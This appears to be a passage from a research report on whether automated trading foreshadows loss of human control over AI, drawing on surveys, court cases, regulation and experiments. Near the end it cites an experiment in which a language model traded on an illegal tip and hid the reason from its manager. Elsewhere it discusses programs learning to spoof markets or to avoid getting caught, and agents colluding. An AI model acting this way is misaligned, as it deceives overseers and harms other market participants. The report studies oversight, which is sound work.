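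Other developers do not accept it. In *The Virtue of Simplicity*, Hansen (2020) interviewed quants, the mathematically trained staff who build such models, and found that they deliberately kept their models simple. A complicated model is more likely to fit chance patterns in past data that will not recur, so simplicity can improve results as well as keep the model understandable. In *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, Borch and Min followed one firm's efforts to explain its neural network's trading predictions. Staff described the system partly in human terms and also adapted some of their own thinking to how it worked.

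Later descriptions are more pessimistic. In *Stock markets are facing a major challenge*, Borch (2022) wrote that a second generation of trading algorithms was designing strategies too complicated for people to understand. Borch's 2026 book, *Trading Beyond Understanding*, draws on more than a decade of fieldwork. The University of Copenhagen (2026), where Borch works, describes the book's subject as "trading automatons" that are opaque even to their designers.

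The finding that some developers cannot explain their own learned trading strategies is some of the best evidence for treating algorithmic markets as a precedent for gradual disempowerment, because it concerns single programs. In the accident reports, investigators could usually explain what one firm's program had done and struggled only to explain whole markets. With learned strategies, firms have some of the same difficulty explaining their own programs. It is unclear how widespread this is, because interviews can establish that some developers cannot explain their systems, but not what share of trading those systems carry out.

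### Careful firms in a fragile market

Min and Borch also asked whether careful firms are enough to make a market safe, drawing on two theories of industrial accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so closely connected that people have no time to step in. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control replied that some organizations run dangerous technology for years without a disaster because they look for small failures and learn from them.

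Tyler Capital resembles the carriers, but the market around it fits Perrow's description. Late price data, for example, set off some of the automatic stops that removed buyers during the flash crash. Trading firms buy fast price data directly from each exchange, and MacKenzie found that they check it against the slower public feed. On 6 May 2010 the New York Stock Exchange's direct feeds ran about 0.008 seconds late, but its public data on several shares fell more than 20 seconds behind on average. Many firms' programs detected the mismatch and stopped trading, as designed.

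The US regulators concluded that these pauses did not play a dominant part in the crash. Other researchers disagree, and MacKenzie thought they might be right. Either way, the managers of each firm could have explained their own rule without foreseeing what would happen when many firms applied it at once. Min and Borch suggest that exchanges should require market makers to stay in the market more of the time, including when prices are turbulent. They do not propose a return to human speed, which they think very unlikely.

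### What the surveys count

Surveys reach more firms than fieldwork can, but their questions are usually about AI in finance generally. The UK's main survey, by the Bank of England and the FCA, covers banks, insurers and investment firms, many of which trade little. The 118 firms in the 2024 edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, reported that 55 percent of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making and that 2 percent were fully autonomous. Of these firms, 46 percent said they had a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, and 34 percent a "complete understanding". Understanding was partial mainly because firms had bought models from outside suppliers.

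The regulators added detailed questions about AI agents to the next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported the results.

| What firms reported in 2026 | Share of firms | Firms asked |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI of any kind | 86% | All respondents |
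| Have deployed AI agents | 80% | Full survey |
| Have agents that support human decisions | 80% | Full survey |
| Have agents that act within predefined rules | 46% | Full survey |
| Have agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% | Full survey |
| Have agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | Full survey |
| Use or plan to use agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades | At most 9% | Full survey |

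The 2 percent in this table is a share of firms, about two of the 105, whereas the 2 percent in 2024 was a share of AI uses. Comparing them cannot show whether autonomy has grown.

Firms mostly use agents away from the trading desk, most commonly to help with office work and write code. About 16 percent of firms used agents to communicate with customers automatically, and 34 percent either did so or planned to. At most nine or so firms expected to let agents execute trades within a year, according to DIGIT. The survey also covers insurers and other firms with no trading desk, so this share could be higher among firms that trade heavily.

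A global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reported in Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), shows a similar pattern, though none of the figures cited here measures trading. Customer support was the most common use that deals directly with clients, at 74 percent. Fraud detection, at 58 percent, and credit risk models, at 54 percent, were the most common uses for risk and compliance. Over half of the firms were experimenting with agents, and about 21 percent had gone beyond the pilot stage. In *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon says it thinks these were mostly young technology companies with products built for narrow, repeatable tasks.

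The surveys therefore leave out most of what trading firms have automated. An execution algorithm with fixed rules may not count as AI, and a high-frequency firm could truthfully report that it has no AI agents while its programs send millions of orders a day. The low figures for autonomous trading are good evidence that firms have kept the newest kind of software away from live orders, but not that people make most trading decisions.

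Firms' answers about understanding are less reassuring. Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important in 2026, up from 35 percent two years earlier. The Chinese news site Phoenix, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), reported that only 24 percent of firms claimed a deep understanding of such systems, and that 81 percent relied mainly on assurances from the supplier. A bank that rents a neural network may be unable to examine or retrain it, which a developer can do even without being able to explain it.

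The firms themselves gave all these answers, and a firm has reasons to tell its regulator that people are in charge. It has fewer reasons to admit that it does not understand its own systems, so actual understanding may be lower than the survey suggests. The regulators present the results as evidence about the participating firms rather than the whole industry, and warn against comparing them closely with earlier years.

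### What "human in the loop" can mean

Firms often reassure regulators and clients that there is a "human in the loop". The phrase can describe at least five arrangements, which give the person very different amounts of control.

| Arrangement | Example in trading | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every order | Three of the 26 AI systems for trading options | Approval becomes a habit |
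| A person approves unusual orders | UK firms' agents that need approval for certain actions | Nobody foresaw the kind of order that causes harm |
| A person watches and can stop the program | Tyler Capital's head of trading | The program does harm faster than the person can react |
| A person sets limits beforehand | CME's automatic five-second pause in 2010 | The limits go out of date |
| A person reviews the results later | Tyler Capital's review after the cable incident | The harm is already done |

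Having a person approve every order may not be the safest arrangement, since automatic limits stopped far more of Citigroup's mistaken order than its trader did. The arrangements work best in combination, because a limit can act in microseconds and a person who watches or reviews trading can notice when the limit no longer makes sense.

A firm's policies are weak evidence of which arrangement it uses. In the 2026 UK survey, 94 percent of firms had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants thought their usual methods of checking and controlling models were working less well as AI agents moved into core work. This admission is stronger evidence than a reassurance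 would be, because it was not in the firms' interest to make it.

The tool reading depends on whether someone can tell when the program or its limits are wrong and has the authority and time to act. Tyler Capital had such a person. Both it and Knight Capital could have said they had humans in the loop, but Knight had no one in that position on the morning it failed.

### The forecast that computers would replace traders

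In 2011 a panel led by Clara Furse, a former head of the London Stock Exchange, examined the future of computer trading for the UK government's Foresight project. *Algorithmic trading to replace humans in the stock market* (Braconnier, 2011) summarized the panel's working paper as a forecast that algorithms would soon replace human decision-making in share markets. The working paper compared traders with car workers replaced by robots, and described people as slow hardware with limited bandwidth. It also predicted that demand for people who develop algorithms would rise. At the time, computers accounted for about a third of UK trading and three-quarters of US trading.

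The forecast was largely right about the traders who carried out orders or quoted prices in the most heavily traded markets. CME closed most of its futures trading pits in 2015, when only about 1 percent of its futures volume still passed through them. Nanette Byrnes reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2017 that Goldman Sachs's US share-trading desk in New York had employed 600 traders in 2000 and had two left. About 200 computer engineers supported the programs that did most of the trading, as the panel would have expected. These figures don't represent trading jobs in general, because they come from one desk at one bank that handled the kind of trading that is easiest to automate.

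Portfolio managers still choose many investments, and traders still choose and supervise the algorithms that carry them out, so the panel was wrong, or at least early, about the decisions behind the orders. For example, the asset manager Acadian automates much of its trading, but in Lyudvig's *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (2026), its deputy chief investment officer, Alex Voitenok, described a system that works with human oversight.

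Traders expect to keep this work for now. In November 2026, they told the trade publication Risk.net that AI agents able to do their jobs were a long way off, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of relationships between people (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Traders have an interest in this conclusion, and those who lost their jobs in the pits were not interviewed. Still, their employers' behaviour is consistent with it. Phoenix, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in the same month that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not allow AI to decide trades by itself.

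Other reports seem to contradict this. In *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, Almazora (2026) described large US banks using agents for real work in trading and treasury departments. Both accounts can be true, because an agent on a trading desk may gather information or check records without choosing what to buy. In *An agentic bank?* (October 2026), Alexander and Xiao advised readers to be sceptical of banks' claims about AI adoption because the industry had no clear definition of it.

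Banks' caution about handing trades to AI agents suggests that fear of losses, and of having to answer for them, can for a time outweigh competitive pressure to delegate as soon as the technology allows. That caution may not last. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in April 2026 that firms had not yet adopted AI agents in a way that threatened the financial system, but that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly" (Breeden, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). She has also suggested that such agents may need new rules (Banking Exchange, *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*).

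The loss of trading jobs could also make delegation harder to reverse. Senior traders interviewed for Foresight's *Structured interviews of computer based traders* stressed that informal contact between people was critical when systems failed. According to earlier work by MacKenzie, cited by Min and Borch, the few specialists still on the New York Stock Exchange floor limited some of the turmoil during the flash crash. The engineers who have replaced such traders can repair a faulty program, but they may not know whom to call or what price to offer while it is switched off.

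## Legal and ownership records: who controls trading programs and answers for them

Every trading program has an owner, and the law places duties on whoever runs it. Company accounts, rulebooks and court files therefore show who keeps a program's profits and who pays when it does harm, subjects that traders and engineers seldom discuss in interviews.

### Who owns the largest firms, and what they earn

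A few specialist firms do much of the automated market making in US shares and options. Two of them, Jane Street and Citadel Securities, are private and share their results mainly with lenders and investors, so the public learns their figures through the financial press.

| Firm | Who controls it | Income in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | Its senior staff | $20.5 billion in net trading revenue |
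| Citadel Securities | Its founder, Ken Griffin, who owns most of it | $9.7 billion in net trading revenue |
| Virtu Financial | Its founder, Vincent Viola, who holds most of the votes although anyone can buy shares | $2.9 billion in revenue, $535 million in net income |

Jane Street took in a further $17.3 billion in the first half of 2025. Most of this money cannot come from speed races in shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake in those races worldwide, and Jane Street took in four times that in 2024, before paying its staff. It also quotes prices for bonds, options and exchange-traded funds, and holds some positions for much longer than a high-frequency trader does.

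In 2024 India's securities regulator, SEBI, reported that individuals trading share futures and options lost about 610 billion rupees (roughly $7 billion) in the year to March, before costs. Professional trading firms and foreign investors gained about the same amount, and trading programs earned at least 96 percent of the profits in each group. These figures fit the precedent reading's prediction about gains better than anything in the US or British data. But the individuals had chosen to bet against professionals on short-term price movements, and would probably have lost money to human professionals too.

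In July 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused Jane Street of manipulating an index of Indian bank shares to profit from options. It barred the firm from the market and ordered it to deposit about $570 million. Jane Street denied the accusation and appealed, but it paid the deposit, and SEBI lifted the ban within three weeks. Whatever the outcome, a regulator was able to shut one of the world's most profitable automated traders out of a large market.

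All of these firms' profits go to human owners. Griffin can close a strategy, replace the people who designed it or sell the firm, and Jane Street's partners can do the same if they agree. So far, automation has shifted influence to a smaller group of people who own better software, away from the floor specialists and bank dealers who used to quote prices. This is closer to the concentration of power that Tom Davidson fears than to a loss of influence by people in general.

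The two could still occur together if the owners also lost control of the programs. The best evidence that some owners have begun to lose control is Borch's finding that, with certain kinds of machine learning, nobody at a firm may know why a strategy makes money. An owner in that position can switch the program off, but has little more than its past results to help decide whether to do so.

### What savers can steer

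The nurse with the workplace pension has far less influence than these owners. *The Future of Finance*, a 2010 report from the London School of Economics, argues that this weakness comes from investing through agents such as fund managers, who know more than their customers and have different aims. The agents can therefore keep most of the returns from financial innovation. This argument does not involve computers, so if savers benefit little from a new trading technology, the cause may be the agents who invest for them.

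Savers benefited from the early automation of US share trading, even though they had no control over it, because spreads narrowed when the New York Stock Exchange automated its quotes.

A pension fund's trustees have somewhat more control. They can write a limit on trading costs into the mandate, ask the manager to compare the price of each trade with the market price when the order arrived, and move the money elsewhere if the results are poor. Few trustees know enough to specify how an execution algorithm should work, but the law partly makes up for this. In the European Union, for example, a firm carrying out a client's order must take "all sufficient steps" to get the best possible result.

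Votes give savers limited control over trading, because an index fund owns shares in hundreds of companies but its manager normally casts the votes. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst calculated in 2019 that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. All three managers have since begun to let some clients choose a voting policy from a short list.

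Savers would have no control over trading programs even if they could personally cast every vote attached to their shares. Shareholders in a furniture maker can vote to replace its directors, but they can't vote on the programs that trade its shares. A nurse's pension fund cannot vote at Jane Street or Citadel Securities, because neither sells shares to the public. It could buy shares in Virtu, but Virtu's founder, Vincent Viola, would outvote it.

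Large investors have had some success by acting together. Several fund managers put money into IEX, a US trading venue that delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds so that its computer can update certain prices before fast traders can trade at the old ones. IEX became a full stock exchange in 2016 but has attracted only a few percent of US share trading, and most trading still takes place on faster markets.

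Savers already had little influence when people did the trading, and these records contain no evidence that automation took away any of their votes or rights.

### The duties on trading firms

Savers cannot supervise trading programs, so the law requires the firms that run them to do so. The most detailed rules are the European Union's RTS 6, which has applied since 2018. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes RTS 6 as requiring firms to test an algorithm before using it, check its orders before they reach the market, monitor it in real time and keep records of what it did.

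The rules are quite specific about some of these duties:

- A firm needs a kill switch.
- Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.
- Each year the firm must test whether its systems can cope with twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months.
- A strategy that has traded repeatedly must shut down after a set number of executions, until a designated member of staff restarts it.
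- Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work.

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, is less detailed. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It applies to brokers, including those that let customers send orders straight to an exchange. Before an order is sent, the broker's systems must check that it would not exceed a credit or capital limit, and must block it if its price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must keep direct control of these checks, so customers cannot bypass them to trade faster. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

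Both sets of rules require people to set limits beforehand and somebody to answer for them, as the tool reading assumes, but they let firms decide the size of most limits. Knight Capital was subject to the US rule and Citigroup's London business to the British version of the European one, yet each lacked the limit that would have mattered most. Authorities usually find out that a limit is missing only after the loss.

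In February 2026, the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, published a briefing on algorithmic trading. According to Ren and colleagues, it holds a firm fully responsible for algorithms obtained from outside suppliers and extends existing expectations about governance and explainability to AI. UK firms rely on such suppliers for many of their most important AI systems. A firm that answers for a supplier's algorithm may still be unable to obtain the explanation it owes its regulator.

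The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Algorithmic trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Ren and colleagues conclude that these requirements may not apply directly to trading agents.

### US guidance on models leaves out AI agents

US banks also have to manage model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. From 2011 the main guidance was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and a second bank regulator. It called for staff who had not built a model to check whether the reasoning behind it was sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened.

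On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The regulators described both as novel and rapidly evolving. Banks that use AI agents must still manage the risks under their wider duties, but they no longer have a US model risk standard for doing so.

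Ren and colleagues explain why the older approach is hard to apply. Rules for trading software rest on three assumptions:

1. Somebody has written down the logic behind a decision, and others can inspect it.
2. The system's record of what it owns is the firm's own book, which staff compare with outside records every day.
3. An approved version of the program, given the same inputs, will do the same thing until somebody deliberately changes it.

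An AI agent built on a language model breaks all three. It can generate a reason for a trade, but the reason may be false. It keeps its own memory, which can influence orders days later. It may respond differently to the same inputs. The supplier may also update the underlying model without telling the bank, so staff may not have approved the version in use.

US regulators had a reason to leave agents out, because a checklist that assumes repeatable behaviour could have given banks false confidence. But other countries have made the opposite choice. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority applies its principles to every model that informs a business decision, including AI, and amended them six days after the US change. Canada's guideline on model risk, which takes effect in May 2027, also explicitly covers AI.

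Both countries expect firms to rate each model by how much damage it could do, and to check the riskiest ones more thoroughly. Ren and colleagues note that a bank can rate a conventional model from its documented use, whereas an agent may start using new tools or trading more often after a small change to its instructions. They suggest rating an agent by its observed behavior, including how often people override it. None of the studies they reviewed rated an agent this way.

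SR 11-7 and its replacement are guidance for banks, so they do not apply to non-bank specialist firms such as Jane Street.

### A tampered model at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager that relies heavily on computer models, is a test of how well legal duties work when the fault lies inside a program. According to the SEC, staff knew by March 2019 that too many people could change the settings of the firm's live trading models, which were stored in a loosely protected database. Some employees warned senior managers, but the firm did not fix the weakness until August 2023.

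In the meantime, one researcher changed the settings of more than a dozen models without authorisation. The changes affected what the firm bought and sold for its clients. Some funds made over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, and others made $165 million less. Prosecutors charged the researcher in September 2025, alleging that he made the changes to increase his pay, by making models that largely duplicated existing ones appear to add something new.

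Two Sigma repaid the $165 million. In January 2025 it also agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC relied on the general duties of an investment adviser to look after clients' interests, have adequate procedures and supervise staff, so it did not need a special law on algorithms.

The case supports the tool reading because investigators could identify the person who changed the models and the managers' failure that made it possible, and the clients got their money back. But people were answerable only afterwards. The firm knew of the weakness for more than four years and left it in place. Clients could not have detected the tampering from a statement of returns, and the trades would have looked ordinary to an exchange.

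The SEC also penalised Two Sigma for requiring departing employees to declare that they had not filed a complaint with a government agency. Outsiders depend on staff to report problems with a firm's trading models, since few others can see the models. Protecting those staff matters more now that fewer people are involved in each trade than in the days of clerks and floor traders.

### Laws that depend on intent

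Laws against market manipulation are harder to apply to a program that has learned its own strategy. US law, for example, defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it. In 2015 Michael Coscia became the first person a US jury convicted of spoofing. The programmer who wrote Coscia's software testified about what Coscia had asked for, which helped prosecutors show his intent.

A learning program can start placing fake orders without being told to. Suppose a firm trains one to earn as much as possible, and it learns that it can buy at a lower price by first placing large sell orders and then canceling them. This affects other traders just as it would if a person had planned it, even though nobody asked for the fake orders and staff may never have noticed them.

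The legal scholar Alessio Azzutti and two colleagues argued in 2021 that laws that depend on intent are poorly suited to such programs. A program has no state of mind that a court can judge, and its developers may not have wanted the manipulation or been able to foresee it. If the developers cannot explain how the program reached its strategy, an authority will also struggle to connect the harm to any particular decision they made.

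Several rules narrow this gap. The EU's market abuse rules also cover orders that are likely to give a misleading signal, whatever the trader intended, although criminal penalties still generally require intent. Authorities can also punish a firm for poor controls without showing that anyone meant to disturb the market, as the SEC did with Knight and the FCA did with Citigroup. RTS 6 requires firms to scan their own trading for signs of manipulation, so a firm that overlooked its program's fake orders might well have broken that rule.

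Punishing a firm for poor controls usually ends in a fine, which a profitable firm can treat as a cost of doing business, whereas Coscia went to prison. This approach also works less well against a firm that followed the rules and still produced a manipulative program.

In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee suggested that firms could deal with the problem earlier, by training a trading program on the regulator's rule book, much as the AI company Anthropic trained a model to follow a written "constitution". Hall added that firms would have to keep reinforcing the rules, because a program that goes on learning can forget them. They would also need to test whether the program had learned to comply or only to avoid getting caught.

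### Whether authorities can see what happened

After the 2010 flash crash, US regulators had to assemble records from many exchanges and brokers in different formats. In response, the SEC ordered the exchanges in July 2012 to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, that would track every order in US shares and listed options from the customer to the trade. Disputes over cost and design, and the replacement of the first contractor, delayed it for years. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020, and the part that identifies customers was not complete until 2024.

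Critics then objected to the database on grounds of cost and privacy. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers. In July a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's plan for dividing the costs between exchanges and brokers. The SEC began a broad review of the system that year, while brokers continued to report their orders.

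For most investigations of US shares, the trail is much better than what regulators had in 2010. But it does not cover futures, where the flash crash began, or Treasury bonds, which swung on 15 October 2014. Brokers' clocks may also differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, thousands of times longer than the few microseconds that separated winners from losers in the London races. Investigators can see which firms sent orders, but cannot always tell from brokers' records who acted first.

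In Europe, a firm must give the authorities a code identifying any program that decides on a trade or carries it out. The US trail has no such code. Regulators can use it to compare everything that one program did across several markets, although the code does not show why the program acted as it did.

The long delay counts somewhat against the reading of trading programs as tools. Regulators knew what database they wanted, and building it was a matter of money and cooperation, but competing institutions took more than a decade to provide it. Trading programs changed much faster over the same period.

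### Whether authorities can reverse what happened

Exchanges can cancel trades, as they did after the flash crash. The London Metal Exchange used this power far more broadly in March 2022. Many traders, including Tsingshan, a large Chinese producer, had bet that the price of nickel would fall. When the price rose, they needed to buy nickel contracts to limit their losses, and their buying pushed the price up further. On 8 March it more than doubled within hours, to over $100,000 a tonne.

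The exchange suspended trading at 8:15 a.m. and then cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. It argued that it would otherwise have had to demand almost $20 billion in additional security from its members, and that several could not have paid. The hedge fund Elliott sued for $456 million over the profits it had expected from the cancelled trades, and Jane Street sued for $15 million.

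The High Court ruled against both in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The judges found that the exchange's rules gave it the power to cancel the trades and that it had used that power rationally and fairly. They did not decide whether cancelling the trades was the best response.

A person could therefore undo a morning's trading in an important market, against the wishes of one of the most sophisticated automated firms, and courts upheld the decision. This is direct evidence that authorities can reverse outcomes. But the cancellation moved billions of dollars from traders who had been right about the price to those who had been wrong. It also damaged confidence in the exchange, and traders were slow to return to its nickel market.

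The squeeze came from positions that people had built up over months, not from programs escaping human control. In the early hours of 8 March, the exchange's automatic price bands were blocking orders too far from the current price. The relatively junior staff on duty widened the bands and then suspended them, which let the price rise faster. In March 2025 the FCA fined the exchange £9.2 million, partly because it had not prepared those staff to recognise a disorderly market or to call their superiors.

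The exchange later limited how far metal prices can move in a day. Its customers now accept slower trading on extreme days.

### How supervisors have changed their position

Bank of England officials have written about AI trading in unusual detail. In May 2024, one of them, Hall, imagined two trading programs built on neural networks: "Val", which estimates what assets are worth, and "Flo", which predicts what other traders will do. He feared that programs like Val would become too similar and fail together, and that Flo might learn to profit by making a market shock worse.

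Despite these dangers, Hall still thought "the buck stops with the manager", though trading programs would also need internal limits and outside human oversight, including a kill switch. A manager who chose a complicated program over a simpler one could not blame the complexity. If staff relied on a simplified explanation and the program behaved differently, the manager was responsible for the difference too. Hall recommended the more cautious practice, already followed by some firms, of using neural networks to find trading signals and simpler, more predictable programs to carry out the trades.

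Hall also described how competition had already removed people from one kind of trading. As a young trader, he would prepare several trades before US employment figures came out and then rush to make the right one. By 2024, in his view, no sensible person believed they could make money that way.

Hall's principle works well when one firm's program goes wrong, but it leaves open who is responsible when every program works as its manager intended and the market still plunges. No authority fined anyone for the Treasury market's movements in October 2014, because no single firm had caused them.

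In October 2025, Hall told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that AI in financial markets posed no systemic risk at that point, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* by the journalist Les Commons. Hall said that if the Bank of England became concerned, it would normally speak to the firms first and then to regulators. The committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected this description and pointed to its work on scenarios and simulations. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that its Financial Policy Committee had by then asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets.

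In *Agents of change*, a June speech to central bankers, Sarah Breeden (2026) went further than Hall had. Breeden said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic. Breeden still thought that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. But the question for supervisors had widened from whether each firm could use its models well to whether the financial system could observe and contain what the models did together.

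Breeden mentioned two possible safeguards that no single manager could provide. One was a market-wide kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. This resembles the circuit breakers that exchanges already use. The other was to build public policy aims into the agents' goals. This would be new, because regulators have so far told trading firms what their programs must not do and left the programs' goals to the owners.

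Hall's and Breeden's views are compatible, because a manager can be responsible for a program without approving each of its orders, as already happens at every high-frequency firm. But supervisors' expectations of what that responsibility can achieve have changed. In 2024 Hall treated the manager as the main safeguard, though he also wanted the committee to watch for wider effects. By 2026 Breeden doubted that holding managers responsible would be enough.

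Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a Bank of England speech given at a workshop on quantitative finance. In *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski (2026) reported Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten liquidity.

Eight days later, the Financial Policy Committee discussed AI agents at length. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), the committee thought firms were still making limited use of agents in the functions on which the financial system depends. But it concluded that firms' controls, including "arrangements for effective human involvement", would have to change as agents became faster and more independent. It told firms to test whether agents kept to their intended goals instead of assuming they did.

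The committee's most urgent concern was agents that act for consumers, for example by moving a customer's savings to an account that pays more interest. Some banks had already restricted these agents' access to customers' accounts. The committee wanted quick answers about who is accountable for an agent's actions, who pays for mistakes and how customers get their money back. It also wanted firms to be able to trace which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what permission.

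The committee, made up of senior officials, thinks that even agents that did exactly what each customer wanted could cause trouble if many of them moved money at the same moment. There could be a bank run that nobody chose, even though each customer had chosen their agent's goal. The committee now treats this version of the precedent reading's central concern as a risk to prepare for, but it is still a forecast about agents that few people use yet.

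International bodies are taking similar steps. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, on subjects such as management oversight, testing and handling incidents.

### Can anyone reconstruct an AI agent's decision?

Holding a manager responsible for an AI agent requires some way to find out what the agent did and why. Ren and colleagues, whose survey appeared in November 2026, asked whether researchers who build and test AI trading agents keep the records that an investigator would need. They set a simple standard. Using the records alone, a reviewer should be able to reconstruct one decision from five elements:

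- the information the agent used, with the time it arrived
- the agent's stated reasoning
- a link between the order and the intention behind it
- the version and settings of the model
- any approval or override by a person.

None of the reviewed studies recorded all five items, and the most complete recorded three. Researchers often kept the agent's reasoning and inputs, which are easy to save, but seldom recorded who had approved an order or whether the agent would make the same decision again.

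Ren and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. On day 1, an agent receives a false headline about an upgrade for the chip company Nvidia and stores the belief that the company's prospects are good. The agent orders 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. The firm finds a loss on day 9 and opens a review. If the firm saved only the agent's reasoning and its orders, the reviewer would find a sensible argument for buying Nvidia shares but could not see that both purchases were based on the same stored belief, or that the headline behind it was false.

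The agent's own explanation cannot fill the gap. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model traded on an illegal tip and usually hid the real reason from its manager. They therefore rank an agent's stated reasons as the weakest evidence, below the firm's logs and well below broker or exchange records that the agent cannot alter.

Running a model's decision again does not reliably explain a trade either. One study repeated three financial tasks more than 4,700 times with identical inputs. The most capable models gave the same answer between 50 and 96 percent of the time. Small models were almost perfectly consistent, but only 20 to 42 percent accurate. If an auditor reruns the decision behind a suspicious trade and gets a different result, they may be unable to tell whether the model changed, the inputs differed or the first decision was partly chance. This problem is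 rare with older programs that follow fixed rules.

Assigning responsibility is even harder when agents work in teams. In a test on failed tasks outside finance, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the decisive mistake in 14.2 percent.

At least one of these gaps looks fixable. In one design that Ren and colleagues describe, the agent can only propose a trade. Ordinary software with fixed rules then checks the proposal against the agent's mandate and any approvals and, if it passes, issues a permit for that trade alone. In a test, the system rejected all 36 unauthorised trades and allowed all 8 legitimate ones, whereas an agent that only had the rules in its instructions accepted 20 of the 36. The test was small, and the design records who authorised a trade but not why the agent proposed it. Still, it would let a court or regulator identify the person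 or rule that authorised the trade.

These findings concern published research, much of it on prototypes, and a large bank may keep fuller records than an academic team. Ren and colleagues also left out kill switches and order limits, which can prevent harm even when nobody can explain it. Their assessment of what each study recorded is provisional because they could read only summaries of some studies.

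Neither the US rule on brokers' electronic records nor the EU's AI Act settles whether an AI agent's instructions, memory and reasoning count as records that firms must keep. The US rule covers the firm's books and requires brokers to store electronic records so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. Ren and colleagues propose that firms also keep the agent's instructions, memory and reasoning in a form the agent cannot change. Because agents make too many decisions for people to read, a second AI system would search the records and draft findings, each linked to its evidence. A human auditor or supervisor would then sign off on the findings.

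## Experiments with human traders, trading programs and AI agents

In an experiment, researchers can run the same market with and without trading programs, whereas an exchange cannot replay a trading day without them. Researchers also set the asset's value, so they can directly measure how accurate prices are and who gains, which they can only infer from trading records in real markets. But they have to use markets that are small, simple and short-lived.

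### People in charge of trading robots

In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues gave participants control of the trading programs, which researchers operate in most experiments on automated trading. They ran 17 sessions with 137 people at two Australian universities. In each session, about eight people traded a share over 15 periods. The share paid a random dividend averaging 50 cents at the end of every period and was worthless after the last one. The instructions explained that its value therefore started at $7.50 and fell by 50 cents a period. Economists have used this design since the 1980s because it reliably produces a bubble, in which prices start below the share's value, climb far above it and collapse near the end.

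In four sessions, participants traded only by hand. In the other 13, they could also launch simple robots by choosing a type and a price. A "maker" robot kept an offer standing in the order book, and a "taker" robot waited and accepted any offer that met its price. In seven of these 13 sessions, people could stop their robots whenever they liked. In three, a robot ran until the end of the period. In the other three, people could not stop their robots and also paid a penalty if they failed to launch one in time.

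Asparouhova and colleagues expected the robots to shrink the bubbles, because anyone who sets a price in advance has to think about what the share is worth, but the bubbles were just as large. Prices differed from the share's value by an average of $1.79 in the manual sessions and between $1.61 and $2.09 in the three kinds of robot session, and these differences were small enough to be chance. The gap between the best buying and selling prices was wider with robots for the first ten periods.

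Sudden price jumps and falls were also more common early in the robot sessions, while people tried out settings that clashed with one another's. In one session they launched 35 robots in the first period, though only about five were running at any moment. But only the sessions with a penalty had statistically significantly more of these sudden moves than manual trading did. The penalty roughly imitates competition, in which firms that do not automate also lose out. This result gives some support to treating algorithmic markets as a precedent for disempowerment, but it comes from only three sessions, and the deadline may have caused the sudden moves simply by hurrying people.

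The power to stop a robot made no clear difference to how accurate prices were. The bubble came from what participants expected one another to pay, and the robots traded on those expectations, so being able to stop a robot was little help when the person with that power shared the mistake.

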